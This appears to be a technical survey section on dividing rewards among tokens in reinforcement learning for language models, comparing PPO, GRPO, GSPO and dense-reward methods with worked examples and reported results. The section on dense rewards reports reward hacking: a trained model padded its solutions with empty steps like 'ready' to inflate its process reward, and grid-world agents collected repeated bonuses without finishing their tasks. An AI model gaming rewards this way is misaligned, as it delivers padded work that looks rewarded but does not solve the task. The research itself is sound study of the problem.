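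A common baseline is the policy's average score from the prefix. Subtracting it usually reduces the variance, but not always. If the policy chooses A with probability 0.8 at both steps, its average score after the prefix A is 1.6, and subtracting 1.6 raises the variance of the gradient for $z$ from 0.04 to 0.20. The variance rises because B's log probability changes steeply with $z$, and the baseline changes the weight on that slope from 0 to −1.6 on the rare occasions when the policy chooses B after this prefix.

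Some algorithms multiply every token's gradient by the response's total reward instead of the reward-to-go. Shaping changes this total by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect if the algorithm also subtracts the average total for that prompt.

Shaping also can't provide a direction for learning when the scores don't. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong and scores zero, the shaped reward still gives the tokens nonzero weights, but their average contribution to the gradient is zero. A dense reward that systematically leads the model towards its first correct answer has to work by some means other than shaping.

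### When the cancellation fails

The potentials cancel only if the shaping term and the return use the same discount factor. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this condition for a network that predicts how much of a response remains. Suppose a developer uses the best-case reward from the two-token example, which gives 2 points to a first A, and then discounts the second token's reward by 0.9. Under the uniform policy, responses starting with A now average 1.1 and those starting with B average 1.0. Both would average 0.9 with the whole score at the end, so the discount has created a preference for A that was not in the scores.

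Zhang and colleagues also require the potential to be zero at the end of a response and fixed during training. A program could break the first requirement by cutting off responses at a length limit without setting the last prefix's potential to zero. This would change the total reward of only those responses. The second requirement can be relaxed if the gradient uses the full reward-to-go. The potential can then change between updates and still act as a baseline, provided it doesn't depend on the tokens sampled for the current update. It can bias the gradient if different versions of it score different parts of one response, or if the network that computes the potential has already trained on the response it is scoring.

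*Bootstrapping* causes a larger problem. PPO trains a value network $\hat V$ to predict the remaining reward, and commonly estimates the advantage of a token by

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

without discounting. Each $\delta_t$ is the reward shaped with $\hat V$ as the potential. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $G_t-\hat V(s_t)$, so errors in $\hat V$ affect only the variance. With a smaller $\lambda$, they don't cancel, and the prediction partly replaces the reward that actually followed.

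At the extreme of $\lambda=0$, a token's weight depends only on its own reward and the value predictions just before and after it. If $\hat V$ is still zero everywhere, the best-case reward pushes the uniform policy towards starting with A, and the worst-case reward pushes it equally hard towards starting with B. The correct gradient for the first token is zero, because both openings average 1. Subtracting $\Phi$ from $\hat V$ whenever the reward is shaped would leave every $\delta_t$ unchanged, but a network trained from scratch has to learn that adjustment.

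Ahmadian and colleagues tested four values of $\lambda$ with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to 0. They explain that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so variance is low and reducing it further isn't worth the added bias. This explanation may not apply to much longer responses, where one final score is a noisier measure of how much each token contributed.

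Clipping or normalizing individual token rewards can change which response is best. If a developer clips the best-case reward to between −1 and 1, the first A earns 1 instead of 2, and the total for AA falls from 2 to 1. AA is then no better than BA or BB. Subtracting the average token reward from every token is just as risky, because it changes the totals of longer responses more.

### Token weights are not shaping

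Some methods multiply each token's gradient by an importance weight $w(s,a)$ to concentrate training on certain tokens. This differs from dividing the reward by shaping, which subtracts the same number whichever token the model chooses. A weight changes the update by an amount that depends on the token and its score.

For the first token of the example, suppose A has a weight of 2 and B has a weight of 1. Under the uniform policy, both openings average 1 point, so the correct gradient is zero. The weighted gradient for the logit of A minus the logit of B is

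$$\tfrac12(2\times1)\big(\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12(1\times1)\big(-\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac14,$$

which favours A. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the scores makes this gradient zero again. Baselines, and therefore shaping, can thus change the direction of a weighted update. The invariance theorem gives no protection to such a method, which needs its own evidence that it improves the original score.

Weights that depend only on the prefix are safer because they don't favour one next token over another. But a network uses the same parameters at every prefix, so increasing the weight at one prefix can still change the result when its updates conflict with those from other prefixes.

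### What each algorithm treats as the action

The main algorithms differ in how they weight a token and in how they correct for outdated samples.

| Algorithm | Weight on each token's gradient | Correction for outdated samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | An advantage estimated separately at each prefix | One probability ratio per token |
| RLOO | The response's score minus the average of the others | None in its basic form |
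| GRPO | The response's score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation | One probability ratio per token |
| GSPO | The same as GRPO | One ratio per response |

RLOO, or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, is the version of REINFORCE that compares each response with others to the same prompt. For $k$ sampled responses, the weight on response $i$ is

$$R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the whole group of $k$ responses, including response $i$. This gives $(k-1)/k$ times the RLOO weight, so the direction of the update is the same. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. With scores of 0 and 1, a one-point difference becomes 2 when half the responses are correct and about 3 when one in eight is correct.

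Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. But RLOO's gradient is exact on average, and sharing the advantage across tokens only adds noise. If a group contains one copy of each response in the two-token example, AA has an advantage of 4/3, AB has −4/3, and the other two have zero. The first A receives 4/3 in AA and −4/3 in AB, so its contributions cancel. The second token's contributions reinforce each other, because AA raises A's probability and AB lowers B's.

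In longer responses, more tokens receive the full score without having affected it, so training needs more samples to average this out. Zhang puts typical solutions to grade-school problems at about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

PPO's value network can reduce this noise if its predictions are good. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) left such networks out of their analysis in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* because they found reliable ones inherently difficult to train at scale.

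### Matching the unit of reward to the unit of update

Generating responses is slow, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the responses come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each response's score by

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

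The product of the ratios $\rho_t$ can become extremely large or small in a long response, so PPO and GRPO multiply each token's gradient only by its own $\rho_t$. This corrects for the changed probability of that token, but not for the changed probabilities of the tokens before and after it.

Zheng and colleagues show when the shortcut is justified. If $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, then

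$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

and the gradient of the right side gives the token-level update. At the policy that produced the samples, every ratio is 1 and the match is exact, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes. But small changes to each token are not enough for a long response. If every ratio is 1.001, the product over 1,000 tokens is 2.7 and the approximation gives 2. Over 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11.

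Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s(y)=\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

Like PPO, GSPO clips the ratio, which stops an update from pushing it further from 1 once it has moved too far. GSPO has only one ratio per response, so clipping it removes the whole response from the update. Lambert justifies this design by arguing that when the reward is for a whole response, the correction should be too. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the response-level probability ratio theoretically well founded and naturally compatible with sequence-level rewards.

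That argument supports the full product of the ratios, but GSPO takes its $|y|$-th root. In the example above, the root is 1.001 for both response lengths, although the correct weights are 2.7 and 22,000. The root measures the average drift per token and is not an importance weight. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this normalization makes the correction biased and that GSPO still needs clipping. GSPO's gradient also divides each response's contribution by its length, so even with fresh samples it isn't the gradient of the expected score when lengths vary.

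Qwen, which developed GSPO, provided the first evidence for it. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO outperformed GRPO on mathematics and programming benchmarks with the same training compute. Such a model uses only some parts of its network, called experts, for each token. After an update, it may send the same token to different experts, which can abruptly change the token's probability. Unlike GRPO, GSPO did not need Routing Replay, an extra procedure that reuses the original choice of experts.

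GSPO also clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet it got better results. Qwen took this as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. The comparison is hard to interpret because GSPO drops all of a response's tokens at once and clips a different quantity than GRPO does.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested which part of GSPO matters by comparing two versions on mathematics problems, using another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family. Both versions clipped whole responses, but only one multiplied the gradient by the response-level ratio. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. This preliminary experiment suggests that GSPO's advantage comes from discarding responses that have drifted too far, rather than from matching the units of reward and correction.

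Zheng and colleagues, who include some of GSPO's developers, later found support for token-level updates in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When they used each batch for only one update, a basic policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable method. The ratios were still useful because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. When they reused batches, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to keep training stable. The mismatch between sequence-level rewards and token-level ratios therefore seems to matter mainly when the policy has moved away from its samples. This was rarely a problem in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, where PPO clipped its loss less than 5 percent of the time and removing the clipping made no meaningful difference.

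Another criticism of GSPO, made in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), is that a single ratio hides which tokens deserve credit. *HISPO* (2026) proposes ratios for segments of a response as a compromise. But GRPO's token ratios don't measure credit either. They measure how much each token's probability has changed since sampling, so they are all 1 for a fresh sample. Finer ratios may correct for that change more accurately, but crediting the tokens responsible for the score requires advantages that differ between tokens.

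### Dense rewards that models exploit

Many dense rewards are not potential shaping, because they change the totals of some responses more than others. The model can then raise its total without improving its answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A correct answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added at most 1 point for each step of the solution.

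The model learned to write more steps. In one published example, it wrote bare headings such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" instead of any working, and the process reward model gave more than 0.9 points for each. It then added steps containing a single word or symbol, such as "ready" or "nothing". These earned 0.12 to 0.20 points each, so 25 to 42 of them earn as much as a correct answer. The response earned 146.42 points in total.

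Gao and colleagues tried several modifications. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Reward during training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 |
| Correctness and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |
| Correctness and normalized step scores, after two passes | 29.66 |
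| Correctness and normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.30 |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.68 |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

*Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing and those below it lose points, so adding steps can't raise the total. *Delta* uses the differences between successive scores. Let $f_k$ be the score after step $k$ and $c$ the reward for a correct answer. The table compares the rewards for any step before the last two, omitting Clip and the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

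| Reward for step $k$ | Reward-to-go from step $k$ |
|---|---|
| Raw score, $f_k$ | $c$ plus the scores of step $k$ and all later steps |
| Delta, $f_k-f_{k+1}$ | $c+f_k$ |
| Potential shaping, $f_k-f_{k-1}$ | $c-f_{k-1}$ |

When raw scores are used as rewards, every empty step adds to the reward-to-go of all the steps before it. Delta prevents this because the later scores cancel in the sum.

But Delta differs from potential shaping. Its reward for step $k$ depends on the next step, which the model has not yet written when it chooses step $k$. Its reward-to-go includes the score of the step being chosen, which isn't a baseline and so changes the expected gradient. Delta therefore lets the process reward model influence the average update, but only through that one step's score. With potential shaping, the process reward model would affect only the variance of the updates.

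Delta also leaves a small incentive to add another step instead of ending the solution, because the final step earns only $c$, while an earlier step with a positive score $f_k$ earns $c+f_k$. Applying Clip first removes this incentive by making the step scores zero or negative, which may be why the combination did best.

The evidence that these rewards prevent a collapse is much stronger than the evidence that they improve on rewarding correctness alone. Compared with that baseline, raw step scores lowered accuracy by 19 points, while Clip and Delta together raised it by 0.86. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.65 points. Across six models, the change ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. The gains were more consistent when the models sampled their answers at random, and all six improved by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

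Penalizing length is not a reliable remedy. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with empty or repeated steps and found that the padded versions could still score higher under a fixed penalty per step. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough. A length penalty can also reduce accuracy. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, training a 30-billion-parameter model with a length penalty reduced its answers to the 2025 AIME problems from 6,595 to 5,599 tokens each, but its accuracy fell from 60.0 to 51.3 percent.

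Similar failures occur outside text. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write dense rewards for agents in small grid worlds. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which an agent collects repeated bonuses without finishing its task. On a task of crossing a gap in lava, the agents succeeded 38 percent of the time with the extra reward and 64 percent without it.

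Dense rewards outside the shaping class can also help when success is rare. In a larger world where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, it succeeded 2.3 percent of the time with the original reward. After the language model revised its dense reward using results from short training runs, the agent succeeded 97.6 percent of the time. The revised reward was not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, so the only way to tell whether it worked was to measure the success rate separately from the reward.

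## Methods that divide a response's score among its tokens

Dense rewards that add bonuses to the response's score can lead a model away from good answers. It is safer to keep the score and change only how it is divided among the tokens. Developers have based the division on a reward model's output on unfinished text, its attention weights, a DPO model, or extra sampled completions. Several methods from 2026 instead adjust each token's weight in the policy update.

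### Changes in a reward model's output

Developers usually read a reward model's score at the last token, but its output layer can produce a number at every token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the changes in this number as token rewards. If $R(x,y_{\le t})$ is the output after token $t$, that token earns

$$\tilde r_t = R(x,y_{\le t}) - R(x,y_{<t}).$$

Along a response, the intermediate outputs cancel:

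$$\sum_t \tilde r_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing),$$

where $R(x,\varnothing)$ is the output for the prompt alone. Every response to a prompt therefore loses the same amount from its total. This is potential shaping of a reward that pays the whole score at the end. The potential is the reward model's output at unfinished prefixes and zero at finished responses. Shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, even if the outputs for unfinished text are poor. They may well be, because reward models train on complete responses.

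Suppose that in the two-token example, a reward model outputs 0.8 for the prompt alone and 1.2 for the prefix A. The tokens of AA then get rewards of 0.4 and 0.8, and those of AB get 0.4 and −1.2. Each response's rewards add up to 0.8 less than its score.

On text, RED's reward is an ordinary arrival-state reward. Li and colleagues think it violates the Markov property because it depends on the previous state as well as the current one, but the current prefix contains the previous one. An appendix also claims that DPO can implicitly perform any division of the score, but its derivation wrongly cancels the normalizers at each position. As with ADPO, these normalizers differ once two responses have diverged.

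RED adds no training and very little computation, because the reward model already processes every token. Li and colleagues tested it with PPO on Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Method | Reward-model score | GPT-4 wins (%) | GPT-4 losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | 1.455 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
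| LLaMA 7B | PPO with RED | 3.475 | 59.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.965 | 38.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with RED | 5.625 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO | 4.155 | 28.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO with RED | 4.504 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

RED raised the reward-model score each time, but with the two newer models it increased losses about as much as wins. When GPT-4 compared RED directly with PPO on Llama 3, RED won 41 percent of comparisons and lost 29 percent. The reward-model score is also what training maximizes, and Li and colleagues found that higher scores went with larger departures from the reference policy.

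The proof in the RED paper shows that with exact value predictions, PPO's advantages are the same with or without shaping, so any improvement from RED must come from errors in the value network. Those errors affect the updates because the experiments used $\lambda=0.95$. In the advantage formula, RED has the same effect as adding the reward model's output to the value network's predictions. If that output is a reasonable forecast of the final score, the value network has less to learn.

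This explanation can't account for the results with RLOO, because shaping has no effect on the basic form of RLOO. Yet the Nectar score with LLaMA rose from −0.079 to 0.253. Either this version of RLOO gave tokens separate weights, or the difference is variation between runs.

Another test suggests that such variation could be large. Li and colleagues restored the constant $R(x,\varnothing)$ by spreading it evenly over each response's tokens, which can't change the best policy. The score on training prompts barely changed, from 3.345 to 3.339, but the score on test prompts fell from 3.475 to 2.772.

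They also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. RED still beat PPO when the noise was as large as the ordinary variation among a response's token rewards, so the gain probably doesn't depend on crediting exactly the right tokens. Twenty people judged 97 percent of RED's reward sequences reasonable, but that figure would be more informative if they had also judged randomly shuffled rewards.

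### Attention and shares of the final score

Attention weights determine how strongly a network draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention to divide its final score. In its simplest form, Attention Based Credit (ABC) gives token $t$ the reward

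$$r_t = a_t\,R(x,y),\qquad \sum_t a_t = 1,$$

where $a_t$ is the token's share of the attention. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the division costs almost nothing, and every response keeps its total.

*SCAR* (2025) describes ABC as preserving the best policy through potential shaping. But the potential must depend only on the prefix, and a token's share of the final score depends on text that the model hasn't written yet. The division can therefore change which response the model learns to write, even though each response's total is correct. Suppose AA scored 2 and AB scored 1 instead of 0, and the first token received 90 percent of the score in AA but only 10 percent in AB. The second token would earn 0.2 in AA and 0.9 in AB. An algorithm that weights the second token by its reward-to-go would learn to write AB, although AA has the higher total. Weighting every token by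 the response total would avoid the mistake, but then the division would have no effect. ABC is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the best policy under PPO without further conditions.

Chan and colleagues report that ABC makes learning faster and more stable. But Li and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, found that ABC lowered PPO's score on Nectar from 1.455 to −0.428 with LLaMA and from 3.965 to 2.482 with Llama 3. They suggest that attention doesn't capture how much each token contributed to the response's score.

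*SCAR* replaces attention with *Shapley values*, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that segment is added, taken over every order of adding the segments. This measures a segment's effect on the score more directly than attention does. However, an exact calculation requires scoring every combination of segments, and ten segments have 1,024 combinations. The shares still depend on the whole response, so an algorithm that uses reward-to-go can make the same mistake as with ABC.

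### Log ratios from a DPO model

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, take token rewards from a model trained with DPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model on preference pairs and then runs PPO with the reward

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

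The second term is the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy. The last token also receives $\beta_3 r(x,y)$, the score from an ordinary reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

RTO changes a response's total reward. Apart from the penalty, the total is the reward model's score plus the DPO model's log ratio for the whole response. These two scores would rank responses identically if both models had learned the same preferences perfectly. In practice they differ, so the best policy for the combined reward may not be the best one for the reward model's score alone.

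A variant called RS-PPO subtracts the DPO model's total at the last token, so each response keeps its ordinary score. This is potential shaping, where the potential of an unfinished prefix is the sum of its DPO rewards. As in the analysis of prefix sums, this sum tracks the prefix's soft value if the DPO model is well trained. The sum is therefore a useful early estimate of how the response will turn out, even though DPO's individual token rewards don't reliably locate mistakes.

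Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and varied where in the response they placed the rewards. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Tokens that receive the reward | Response total, before the penalty | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Last token | Large reward model's score | 19.47 | 16.2 |
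| DDPO | Last token | DPO total plus small reward model's score | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | Sentence ends | DPO total plus small reward model's score | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | Every token | DPO total plus small reward model's score | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | Every token | Small reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

DDPO, Semi-RTO and RTO give each response the same total reward and so have the same best policy, but the results improved as the rewards became denser. This is some of the clearest evidence that how a reward is divided among tokens can by itself affect what PPO learns. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, so the DPO model seems to have helped by dividing the reward rather than by adding a second score. The comparison between RS-PPO and PPO is less controlled because RS-PPO's reward model had 1 billion parameters and PPO's had 8 billion, although the larger model should have favoured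 PPO.

RTO requires developers to train and run a DPO model. But Zhong and colleagues estimate that it needs about the same total computing resources as ordinary PPO, because it can use a much smaller reward model and value network.

### Completions sampled from a prefix

Instead of using another model's output to judge a prefix, a developer can have the current policy finish it several times and score the results. *VinePPO* (2024) uses this method to replace PPO's value network. With $K$ completions $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(K)}$ from prefix $s$, the estimate is

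$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R\big(x,y^{(k)}\big).$$

If the whole score comes at the end, the one-step advantage of a token is $\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$, where the value of the finished text is the response's score. These differences sum to $R(x,y)-\hat V(x)$ over the response, so this is potential shaping as in RED, except that the potential comes from sampled outcomes instead of a reward model's output.

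The method works because a prefix is the complete state, so a program can restore that state exactly by feeding the same tokens back to the model. By contrast, an experimenter can rarely return a robot to exactly the same position and momentum.

Suppose the policy in the two-token example chooses A with probability 0.8 at both steps. Its average score is 1.48 from the prompt, 1.6 after A and 1 after B. With enough samples, the two tokens of AA would receive 0.12 and 0.40, and those of AB would receive 0.12 and −1.60. The division changes as the policy improves. Under the uniform policy, the first A would receive 0.

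The estimates are correct on average for the policy that generated them, so the expected gradient is exact with fresh samples and no clipping. A value network's predictions may not be correct on average. *VinePPO* compared both kinds of estimate with the true values for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset and found that only the predictions of PPO's value network were biased.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If the policy succeeds half the time from each of two neighbouring prefixes, and the developer samples eight completions from each, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.25. Few single tokens change the chance of success by that much. Sampling eight completions from every prefix of a 500-token response would also require about a million extra tokens, if each completed response is 500 tokens long. Estimating values only at the ends of ten evenly spaced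 steps would require about 20,000.

### Weights on the advantage

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Four methods from 2026 vary the update across tokens. MRTPO (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*) is for training with several scores at once. P2T (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*) divides the scores that a process reward model gives to steps. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the score among sentences, then among tokens. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) weights tokens by how much training has changed the network's internal state.

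In the table, $A$ is the response's advantage, and $q$, $w$ and $c$ are token weights explained below.

| Method | Update weight or reward for token $t$ | Extra computation | Is the total preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTPO | $\sum_k A_k\big[(1-\beta)+\beta\,q_{k,t}/\bar q_k\big]$ | One pass over the response for each score, plus one | Yes, before rescaling and capping |
| P2T | $A+\alpha R_s(1+\eta w_t)$ | One forward and one backward pass through the process reward model | No |
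| S2T-RLHF | Sentence's share of the score × $c_t$ | Scores for altered versions of each sentence, and a small network | Yes in the formula, but not after clipping |
| ARCA | $A\,w_t$, with $\sum_t w_t=1$ | One pass with the trained additions switched off | Yes, the weights add up to $A$ |

These weights aren't potential shaping, so preserving the total score guarantees less here than in RED. Evidence that the methods reach a good policy therefore has to come from experiments.

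MRTPO is for tasks such as writing SQL database queries, where separate programs check whether a response has the right format, whether the query runs and whether it returns the right result. For each check, the model processes its response with and without the information behind that check, such as an error message or the correct query. The weight $q_{k,t}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's two next-token distributions, which is zero when they are identical, and $\bar q_k$ is its average over the response. In one example, the model's query used the table name "telefone" instead of "phone". The error message changed the predictions most at that word, so the word received most of the penalty.

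This design avoids some of the danger of token weights. The two distributions at position $t$ depend on the text before the token, not on which token the model chose there. When the extra information is also fixed in advance, $q_{k,t}$ is the same whichever token the model chooses there. This argument doesn't cover the whole method, because the error message depends on the whole query, and dividing by $\bar q_k$ makes every weight depend on the rest of the response.

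On SQL tasks, MRTPO was compared with GDPO, a version of GRPO that normalizes each score separately. MRTPO raised average accuracy from 67.3 to 68.6 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6 to 73.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gain is well above the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.2 to 0.3 points, but the smaller model's gain is less than GDPO's standard deviation of 1.7 points. On instruction following, the average rose by 1.2 points with one model and 0.7 with another. Zhai and colleagues found the largest gains on a benchmark whose constraints did not appear in training.

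P2T measures a token's influence by how much the process reward model's score for a step would change if a blank padding token replaced it. Testing each token separately would take one run per token, so Wu and colleagues approximate all the changes at once:

$$\mathcal I_t\approx\nabla_{e_t}R\cdot(e_t-e_\varnothing),$$

where $e_t$ is the vector that represents the token inside the reward model and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for the padding token. The weight $w_t$ is the size of this influence, ignoring its sign, as a share of the total for the step. In a step with a positive score, a token that lowered the score can therefore receive a larger bonus than one that raised it slightly. Wu and colleagues tried using the signs as well, but the results were worse.

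P2T's reported average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 53.8 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 48.0 percent for GRPO, and 35.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, compared with 26.4 percent. P2T also reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the training steps. But GRPO used only the correctness of the final answer, while P2T also used a trained process reward model. With the default $\eta=0.5$, dividing the score of a 20-token step of the response among its tokens changes each token's reward by an average of only 2.5 percent. Most of the added signal is the step's score itself, which every token in the step receives, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the value of dividing that score among tokens.

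Chen and colleagues argue against dividing rewards too finely. People judge claims and sentences, and their labels are noisy, so assigning the score directly to tokens may amplify the noise. S2T-RLHF substitutes alternatives for each sentence and measures how the reward model's score changes. A formula based on Nash bargaining then turns these measurements into sentence utilities $u_i$, and sentence $i$ receives

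$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}R(x,y).$$

The bargaining formula maximizes the product of the utilities, which discourages giving any sentence a tiny share. A small network then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, using positive weights $c_t$ that add up to 1. Since every share is positive, a false sentence in a response with a positive score still earns a positive reward. Chen and colleagues report more stable training and competitive, but not clearly better, results on preferences.

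In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewards for every token worked better than rewards at sentence ends. The results may differ because the methods use the division differently. Errors in the division only add noise to the updates under potential shaping, but they can change the direction of learning when the division scales the updates. A coarser division may be safer in that second case.

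ARCA is for models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. Lafuente-Mercado argues that LoRA interferes with token weights based on a token's improbability, the model's uncertainty or the model's distance from the reference policy. The adapter changes the output probabilities so little that, after normalization, the token weights can become nearly equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. Both problems can be detected with the effective-token ratio, $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, which is 1 when all $T$ tokens have equal weight and 0.001 when one token in a 1,000-token response has all the weight.

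ARCA instead makes $w_t$ proportional to the size of the change that the adapter causes in the network's last internal layer. In a small set of runs with Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, this gave weights between the two extremes and accuracy competitive with the alternatives. The weights varied between tokens in these runs, but the token where training has changed the network most is not necessarily the one that made the answer right or wrong. Because the weights add up to 1, ARCA also divides each response's contribution by its length, as GSPO does.

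### How much data token rewards can save

Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer token rewards. Suppose a learner is looking for the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$. The score is the log probability that a strong model $\pi^*$ gives to the whole response, and the token rewards are the log probabilities it gives to the individual tokens. They assume that $\pi^*$ gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, where $\xi$ is usually much smaller than $H$. A learner given only scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses, while one given token rewards needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$, according to their Proposition 3.2.

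Log probabilities are never positive, so the running total never increases as the response gets longer. Once a prefix's probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$, none of its continuations can be the best response, so the learner can skip them all.

A four-digit combination lock works the same way. Here $A=10$, $H=4$ and $\xi=0$, because the correct code has probability 1. If the lock shows only success or failure, finding the code can take 10,000 tries. If it also shows the first wrong digit, 36 tries are always enough to work out the code, since nine wrong guesses at a digit leave only one possibility. The proposition gives a limit of 10, which is too low. Its proof counts the prefixes at which the probability first drops below the threshold, but does not account for there being many such prefixes at every length. Multiplying the limit by $H$ fixes this and gives 40 for the lock, still far fewer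 than 10,000.

However, the learner avoids trying every response because of the information in these particular token rewards. Giving the whole log probability at the last token would also be a per-token reward with the same totals, but the learner would again have to try every response. RTO learns from comparisons of whole responses, which contain no information about how the reward is divided among tokens, so it doesn't receive the informative rewards either.

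Their Theorem 4.2 does cover learning from such comparisons. It assumes that the token reward is a linear function of known features, and bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the features of the tokens the best policy would produce. Comparisons can't distinguish token rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so this condition fails if the features can represent every possible shaping. The theorem doesn't compare RTO with a method that learns only a score for the whole response.

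Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This result seems to contradict the proposition. The theorem assumes standard *data coverage*, which means roughly that the data contain a good policy's choices often enough to learn from them.

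Zhong and colleagues study a learner that has no data and must search for a good response, whereas Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study one whose data already include good choices. If one in twenty recorded attempts at the lock used the right code, a learner could identify the code almost immediately from which attempts succeeded, without feedback on individual digits.

Covering single steps can be much easier than covering whole sequences. If a robot passes through ten rooms and picks one of two doors in each at random, every door appears in half the runs, but any given sequence of doors appears in one run in 1,024. People had expected outcome feedback to require coverage of whole sequences. For text, the two kinds of coverage are the same when the state is the prefix, because the last step of a response includes every token before it, so data that cover that step must contain the whole response.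 If a program wrote tokens at random, the best response would appear once in $A^H$ attempts, so the theorem wouldn't rule out the exponential number of attempts in Zhong and colleagues' proposition.

For language models, the chance that the starting model produces a good response therefore matters more than the form of the feedback. If the model solves a problem about once in 20 attempts, outcome feedback can reinforce the correct solutions. If the chance is one in a billion, the learner would need outside information about which partial solutions are promising. Even with good coverage, the polynomial factors can make a large practical difference, since a factor of $H^2$ would be 250,000 for a response of 500 tokens.

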